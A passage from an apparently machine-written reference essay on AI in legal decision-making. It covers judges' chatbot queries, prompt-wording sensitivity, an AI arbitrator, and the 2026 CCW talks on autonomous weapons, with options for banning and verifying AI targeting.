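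The court instead ruled against him because he had stated on his application that he did not install playground equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping". Dictionaries had not settled its meaning, so a clerk asked ChatGPT, which gave a sensible definition and said that installing the trampoline could count. Google's Bard answered that it depended on how broadly one defined the term.

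American courts usually give words their ordinary meaning, and Newsom argued that language models are useful evidence of that meaning because they learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing. He also thought using them could make judging more transparent. Judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary over another, but he printed his questions and the full answers in an appendix. But he rejected any move towards "robo judges" and wanted courts to treat a chatbot's answer as one piece of evidence among several.

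Newsom also concluded that he should have asked only what "landscaping" means, not whether the trampoline qualified. The distinction is useful for military lawyers, because asking a chatbot what "military objective" means is research, while asking whether the van is one invites it to make a legal determination.

Others have not always limited their questions to the meaning of a word. Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models* describes *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 animal cruelty case about a dog left in a car on a 98-degree day. The majority overturned the conviction. The dissenting judge, Joshua Deahl, thought it was common knowledge that the dog was in danger. He asked ChatGPT whether such conditions were harmful, which was a question about the facts of the case.

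Litigants have also used AI to interpret words. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) describes a defamation case decided in March over statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student. The defendants submitted a chatbot's answer to show that "groomer" could innocently mean a bridegroom, a royal servant or someone who looks after animals. The judge said that the word had one obvious meaning in context and that Newsom had not had this use of AI in mind.

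Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how much the wording of such questions matters. They gave 15 models 138 imaginary insurance disputes and asked whether the policy covered the loss, wording the question nine ways. The model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of model and dispute. For the largest Llama models, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" answers by about 45 percentage points.

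These figures exaggerate the problem for a judge using a good chatbot. Some of the models were tiny or had no training in following instructions, and one of the nine versions asked whether the model disagreed with a negative statement, which also confuses people. GPT-4, the strongest model tested but now an old one, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. Even so, someone who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question until a model gives it, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". In court, the other side can try its own wording and show the judge the result, but a targeting officer faces no opposing party who can do this.

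Ordinary meaning would also be less helpful in the law of war. Treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. But a lawyer who learns that people use "excessive" to mean "more than is reasonable" still does not know whether twelve deaths are excessive.

Formal guidance on AI has lagged behind its use in courts. In a 2023 survey cited in UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), 44 percent of the judges and other justice officials who responded had used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) reported that UNESCO released the final guidelines in December 2025, with fifteen principles, including human oversight.

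According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, Canada's guidelines tell judges never to delegate their decision-making authority to AI, while Brazil's rules let judges use AI for support and make them responsible for the final decision. A judge who signed an AI-generated draft without reading it would clearly break the Canadian rule, but under the Brazilian one she might only have to answer for it if the draft turned out to be wrong.

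### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

Arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit in which both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, goes further than any of these courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing (AAA-ICDR (2025)). Both sides have to opt in.

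The software summarises each side's claims from the documents, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary and signs. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that the association expects such cases to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75.

The parties' check is probably better than the arbitrator's, because each side knows the dispute and stands to lose money if the summary omits its best argument. The arbitrator has less reason to look for mistakes. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may review the software's reasoning instead of doing their own. One remedy, as with targeting officers, would be for arbitrators to decide provisionally before seeing the software's answer. It would also help to know how often arbitrators change the outcome, but neither Gorer nor the association's announcement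 gives a figure.

A court may be able to set aside an arbitration award if the arbitrator relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court did so, apparently a novel step. It also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors, such as invented cases. It is similarly difficult to detect whether someone reviewing a military target has relied too much on AI.

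### Persuasive opinions and frozen law

The American law professor Eugene Volokh would be willing to remove the human signature eventually. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes judging a program by its written opinions. If it regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and engineers could protect it from hacking, courts should in principle accept it as a judge. For Volokh, the test is whether the opinions persuade, even if no human judgement lies behind them.

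This test is more demanding than a multiple-choice exam, and it avoids arguments about whether machines really understand law. It also suits areas where lawyers disagree, since an opinion can be persuasive without being the only acceptable answer. But a skilled advocate can write persuasively for either side, so the test may reward eloquence more than judgement.

Readers can assess an opinion only on the facts it gives them, which is a more serious problem for targeting. A program working from the outdated file on the school in Minab could have written the most persuasive opinion in the competition. In a trial, someone representing the school would have told the judge it was full of children.

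Rebecca Crootof, another American law professor, argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (2019) that turning legal rules and procedures into software gives them a new kind of permanence. In common-law countries, judges develop the law gradually as they meet new cases and as social values change. Automated judging built on past decisions could make such changes harder. She does not think pairing a judge with a machine solves this, partly because people may trust the machine too much or too little.

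The AI arbitrator is a good test of her argument. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Aceris Law. If arbitrators in those cases interpreted a certain clause in favour of builders, the software's drafts may do so too. If arbitrators sign those drafts and developers later use the awards as training data, the old interpretation will look even better established.

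Lock-in is less of a danger when a model reads the current law each time. In Posner and Saran's simulated war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed whichever precedent it was given. A model like that could apply a new ruling the day after a court issued it, sooner than many lawyers would. Crootof's warning applies most strongly to systems that learn from past outcomes.

An army might train such a system on its own records of approved strikes. If officers approved those strikes while the limit was 20 expected civilian deaths, the software could keep treating 20 as normal after the generals lowered the limit. Courts have issued so few judgments on proportionality that the software would have little else to learn from. A fixed standard would sometimes protect civilians, though. If engineers had fixed Lavender's threshold at the start of the war, nobody could have lowered it on days when targets ran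 short.

### What a headquarters lacks

The civilian safeguards depend heavily on someone who can contest the result. OQ knew the lender had refused her. She learned her score, complained to a regulator in 2018, and took the matter to a court that referred it to the CJEU. The van's driver does not know he has a score, and an army cannot tell him because, if he is a fighter, the warning would help him escape. An army could appoint an officer to argue against each proposed strike, which might expose weak evidence. But the officer would have only the army's information, whereas the driver knows what is in the crates.

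Courts also have more time than commanders. A judge who is unsure can ask for more evidence, and even the AI arbitrator takes about a month. The commander may have only ten minutes before the van disappears, although waiting a few more hours would do little harm if the target is a building that has been on a list for years.

Judges normally have to give reasons that other people can read. Newsom's critics could repeat his queries because he had published them. An army often cannot publish its reasons for a strike without revealing an informant or a tapped phone. It could still show them to an inspector with a security clearance, and release more when the danger has passed.

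Appeal is the hardest safeguard to replace in targeting. A court can cancel a debt or set aside an award, though Robodebt continued for more than four years even with a tribunal available. Civilian law can let judges and arbitrators experiment with AI partly because someone can still correct many of their mistakes. An investigation into a strike may lead to compensation or punishment, but it cannot bring back the people killed, so most of the checking has to happen before the weapon is fired.

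## Could a prohibition be written, agreed and checked?

A treaty could make some of those checks compulsory before an attack, or ban the systems that make them necessary. Its drafters would need wording that covers only the systems they worry about. States would then have to accept that wording, and someone would have to verify whether armies were obeying it.

### Three bans and four systems

The test in this part is this reference's own, with simplified wordings that come from no official draft. It applies three possible bans.

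- **The weapons ban** forbids autonomous weapons that target people, or whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It follows the two prohibitions that the ICRC wants.
- **The determination ban** forbids machines to make the legal determinations that an attack requires, such as whether a van is a military objective.
- **The authority ban** forbids anyone to treat a machine's output as enough to establish that an attack is lawful. A machine may still produce the output.

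| System | Weapons ban | Determination ban | Authority ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ship-defence gun | Allowed if it is predictable enough | Forbidden by mistake, on a literal reading | Allowed if the captain has her own grounds for switching it on |
| Target-ranking tool | Missed | Caught only if it labels targets as lawful | Caught if officers rely on the score alone |
| Chatbot's legal memo | Missed | Forbidden if it reaches a conclusion | Allowed as advice |
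| Weapon that aborts on seeing a red cross | Allowed | Forbidden by mistake | Allowed |

A ship-defence gun such as the American Phalanx tracks objects by radar and, in automatic mode, fires at those that move like an incoming missile. The weapons ban would not normally cover it. But in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target. One accident hardly makes a weapon unpredictable, and the ban doesn't specify how many accidents would. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit systems that people cannot "adequately" understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). "Adequately" is a standard, like "excessive", so states would have to interpret the ban as well.

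The scope of a ban on targeting people is also unclear. A weapon that homes in on tanks also kills their crews, so the ban has to be limited to weapons that target people directly. A drone that homes in on one man's mobile phone is a harder case, because its maker could argue that it targets an object. Türk's version covers weapons that target people in practice as well as by design. That would include the drone, but it might also include an anti-vehicle weapon that an army mostly uses against motorcycles.

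The determination ban is harder to apply to the gun. In automatic mode, no person assesses whether a particular object is a missile, so a literal reading would forbid that mode, and the navy might lose a ship as a result. Drafters could reply that the captain made the determination when she switched the gun on, since almost anything approaching a warship at that speed is a missile. But a commander who released a swarm of drones over a town could also claim to have made her determination in advance. The treaty would have to specify how exact an advance determination must be, which is a large part of what states already disagree about.

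The best military evidence of software answering legal questions comes from target-ranking tools, which the weapons ban does not cover because they are not weapons. The determination ban looks better suited to them, but a supplier could avoid it by changing the label the software gives a target. Software that marks a van "lawful target" breaks the ban. If it instead marks the van "priority 2, score 82" and officers attack everything above 80, the van is still hit, but the software has stated no legal conclusion. The authority ban depends on what officers do with the score, as the CJEU's ruling on credit scores did. That makes it harder to evade by relabelling, but an investigator would have to find out why the officers approved the strike.

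The determination ban has a similar weakness when a chatbot writes a memo. It would forbid a memo that concludes a strike is proportionate, but allow one that lists six strong arguments for that conclusion. It would also forbid a memo warning that the strike would be a war crime, even though the commander ought to read that warning. Under the authority ban, a lawyer could use any of these memos as she would use a junior colleague's draft, provided she could defend the conclusion herself.

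The determination ban would also remove the red-cross abort, unless drafters limited it to determinations that authorise force. The authority ban needs no such limit and would stop a crew from treating the lack of an abort as proof that a target was lawful.

The determination ban most closely matches the moral objection to machines judging who may die, but it does worst in this test. If drafters narrow it enough to spare the gun and the abort function, most of what is left can be avoided by relabelling a system. The weapons ban and the authority ban fail on different systems, so a treaty could usefully contain both. No government at the UN talks has proposed the authority ban as a treaty rule, and the talks cover only weapons.

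### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. A new protocol binds only the parties that separately join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted conference documents. A government that dislikes a protocol could let it pass and not join. Presumably some prefer to block it because a treaty creates expectations even for states that never sign.

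States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014, and through a formal group of governmental experts since 2017 (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023, *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*). In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations meeting document, 2025), which could be a treaty or something weaker. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

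The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening. It excludes attacks in which people have chosen the specific target, or group of targets, and the timing. In a United Nations transcript from that evening, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood this description. It covers any system that "is capable of" operating this way, whatever its designers intended. A specific group means one that the attackers have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If people choose only a category and the system picks targets within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

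This distinction helps with some cases where targeting software is connected to a weapon. An officer who examines 40 files and sends drones after those 40 people has chosen a specific group, while one who sends drones after anyone with a score above 80 has chosen a category. But if software compiles the list of 40 and the officer approves it with one click, it is debatable whether she has "determined" the group. A system like Lavender would raise this problem if it were connected to drones.

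The wording on human control changed during the talks. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates who referred to the final text in September used the phrase "control and human judgment". "Human" plainly described both nouns in the draft, but a government could argue that the later phrase requires only the judgement to be human.

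Other parts of the report make that reading hard to defend. States must operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for their use cannot pass to a machine. They are to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias. But Italy's delegate said people exercise human judgement and control "directly or indirectly", and "indirectly" could cover a commander who set the limits the day before. Türkiye went further, recording its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also said that "must" in the text only restates duties each state already has.

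Both prohibitions that the ICRC wants are absent. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the group had mostly reaffirmed general principles and had left out a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from a South Korean news magazine, also reported that wording on human control and protection had disappeared. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

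The American delegate at that meeting praised the text for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law. This praise was easy to give because the text imposed no new obligation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary, asks in its subtitle whether the result is "consensus without agreement", which seems a fair description of the result on human control.

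### The Review Conference in November

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. They had very different proposals to consider, which 日本時事新聞 described, drawing on the conference papers.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
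| Seven states seeking a treaty | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disputes while drafting the treaty instead of repeating the same discussion. In a paper dated nine days before theirs, the United States had argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

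*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on talk in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. By Friday the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

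The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The other deletion probably matters more to anyone who wants a ban. Experts can draft a treaty whether they are "negotiating" or "elaborating", but nothing now instructs them to include a prohibition. Thöni still expects them to work out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates.

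The conference endorsed the September report and gave the group two more years. The group will meet in March and in August and September 2027, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Any party can block that recommendation or, later, the protocol itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", Jurist reported.

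The mandate improves on the previous one, which called only for elements of an instrument, but its wording gives the two sides no reason to narrow their differences.

### Who wants a treaty

In September, Russia held that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China welcomed developing new rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Bode, Huelss and colleagues call China's support for a legal ban "qualified" because China defines the banned weapons narrowly. A narrow definition would let China support a ban that affected few of its own weapons.

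European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year. Switzerland wants binding rules but would accept a mix of binding and non-binding ones. France told the September meeting that it could support negotiations but was ready to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Britain welcomed the expert report and asked for "meaningful progress" but did not call for a treaty. Outside Europe, India wanted time for further discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology, while Japan stressed the value of a forum that includes the major powers.

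The published counts of supporters range from 66 to 163 because they answer different questions.

- Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.
- During the conference, the campaign published Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, which is a looser test than the title suggests.
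- Worldwide, the campaign counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, according to Edwards.
- On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The committee vote is the most reliable of these figures because governments cast it themselves. But "an instrument" need not be a treaty, so the 163 may include some governments that would prefer a non-binding text. The campaign's figure of 130 comes closer to measuring support for a treaty, although the campaign has an interest in a high number. On either count, a large majority of states wants negotiations, but the minority includes some of the largest developers of these weapons.

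### Treaties made without the major powers

A majority blocked by a veto can negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners did this with landmines after the CCW agreed only to restrict them. Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, and they signed it fourteen months later, in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and that treaty was ready by May 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

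States could also adopt a treaty through the UN General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and the Assembly adopted the same text days later by 154 votes to 3. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted under the Assembly's procedures would have more formal standing than one adopted at a separate conference, but states could still refuse to join.

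Bode, Huelss and colleagues think agreed norms would be worth having even without the United States, Russia and China, because otherwise the way armies design and use these weapons will go on setting the norms by default. The record of the two earlier treaties gives this view some support. Parties to the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States did not join, but as far as is publicly known it used anti-personnel mines only once between 1992 and 2022, in Afghanistan. The treaty may have contributed to that restraint, although American forces also had little need for mines in those years.

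The cluster munition treaty is less encouraging. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used the weapons heavily since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Over the following winter Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty after years of compliance, citing the threat from Russia.

States will probably find AI targeting harder to give up than either weapon. Many generals in the 1990s doubted that anti-personnel mines were worth the trouble, whereas armies are now rebuilding their headquarters around targeting software. States would give up much less under a treaty limited to weapons that seek out and attack people than under one that also covered the software, and more of the states that have the technology might join it.

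The older treaties were also easier to draft because they could define their subject physically. The cluster munition treaty exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but no measurement of a computer will show whether an officer relied too much on its output.

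### Checking what the software did

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya, apparently without direct human control. Bode, Huelss and colleagues note that this is difficult to verify. The manufacturer's chief executive maintains that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes a button. The drone could leave the same wreckage whether or not an operator pushed the button, and a software update could switch it from one mode to the other the day after an inspection.

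Investigators can sometimes tell from wreckage that nobody was steering a weapon when it struck, for example if a recovered drone has no radio receiver and no cable. Outsiders can also establish where a weapon hit, roughly when, and what was there, so they could check fairly well whether a rule against using autonomous weapons in towns had been broken. They could not check the determination ban or the authority ban this way, because the evidence of a breach would be in software, records or someone's memory.

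Logs are the obvious remedy. For the van, a useful log would record the software version, the cut-off, the score, what the commander saw and for how long, and her reasons. To make tampering detectable, the army could run each log through a program that produces a short code, known as a hash, and deposit only the code with an outside body, which would learn nothing about the operation from it. If anyone later changed a single character of the log, the program would produce a different code, so an investigator could tell whether she was reading the original.

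A hash cannot show that the original record was honest or that the army logged every strike. Satellite pictures could help inspectors find missing logs, since they could pick craters at random and ask for the record of each strike. Honesty is harder to test, because an officer who never looked at the file can still write that she did, although a screen time of four seconds would be evidence against her claim.

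An auditor could look for breaches by examining a random sample of strikes. If a share *p* of strikes broke the rule and she examined *n* of them, her chance of finding at least one breach would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 3 percent of strikes were in breach, a sample of 100 would give her a 95 percent chance. If only 1 percent were, the same sample would give her a 63 percent chance, and she would need to examine about 300 strikes to get back to 95 percent. Three hundred is about 2 percent of the 13,000 targets that American forces attacked in Iran.

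The formula assumes that she recognises every breach she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of identifying at least one in 100 strikes, at a 3 percent breach rate, falls from 95 to 78 percent. That is still a respectable chance of detecting a widespread problem in an army, but the sample is much less useful to the family of one dead driver, because it will probably miss his case.

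The greater obstacle is getting an army to let an auditor in. Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye recorded that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Logs might be easier to negotiate over than code, and they would be more useful for checking the authority ban, because officers would be the ones to break it. But logs can expose informants, phone taps and the limits of a sensor. Governments might show them to a cleared inspector from an allied country and refuse everyone else, which would do little to reassure an enemy.

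Reviews after a strike depend on the attacker in the same way. Investigators without access can identify a bomb fragment and count the dead, but they need the army's files to learn what the commander knew. In late November, for instance, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab school. A treaty could set a deadline for publication, or require a state to explain any secrecy to the other parties. A determined government could still withhold the truth under either rule, but its silence would be more noticeable.

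### Keeping nuclear launches human

Rival governments have made one promise about AI and weapons with no way to check it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

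The 2022 wording is broader than the 2024 statement. A president who alone decides whether to launch satisfies the 2024 statement even if software has given him a false warning of 200 incoming missiles. The 2022 wording also covers the actions that inform his decision, so it raises some of the same issues as the dispute over targeting tools. It still leaves room to argue about which actions are "critical".

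These pledges show that states can reach agreement without inspections. But they are a poor guide to what states would accept for ordinary targeting. A nuclear launch is a single, catastrophic decision that every government hopes never to make, and each side benefits if the other keeps a person in charge of it. A leader gives up very little by promising human control. An army that attacks hundreds of targets a day would need extra staff and time, every day of the war, to keep a similar promise.

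### When the enemy does not comply

The most common practical objection to a ban is that it binds only those who comply. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out of a protocol, it would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons untouched. Weak verification makes this worse, because an enemy could also join and cheat. An army that gave each target fifteen minutes of human review might then face one that did no human review.

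Supporters of a ban can reply that the same is true of the whole law of war. Armies that do not kill prisoners sometimes fight armies that do, yet few people conclude that the rule protecting prisoners was a mistake. Complying can also serve an army's own interests, since undisciplined attacks waste ammunition and alienate allies. A treaty can restrict production and exports too, which would make the weapons harder to buy for states without their own AI industry.

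The reply works better for some bans than for others. The weapons ban in the test above would still let ships defend themselves against missiles, so a navy would lose little by obeying it. The authority ban would barely hinder an attack on a building that has been on a target list for years, but it could be a serious handicap in an artillery duel where the enemy's guns move within minutes. A ban on all targeting software would give a cheating enemy the largest advantage and would be the hardest to verify, so the objection is strongest against it.

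A withdrawal clause could make some governments more willing to accept a ban. The landmine treaty lets a party withdraw with six months' notice, but a party that is at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. This stops a state from dropping the rule when it is most tempted to break it. It also gives a state that expects to be attacked a reason to leave early, as Russia's neighbours did.
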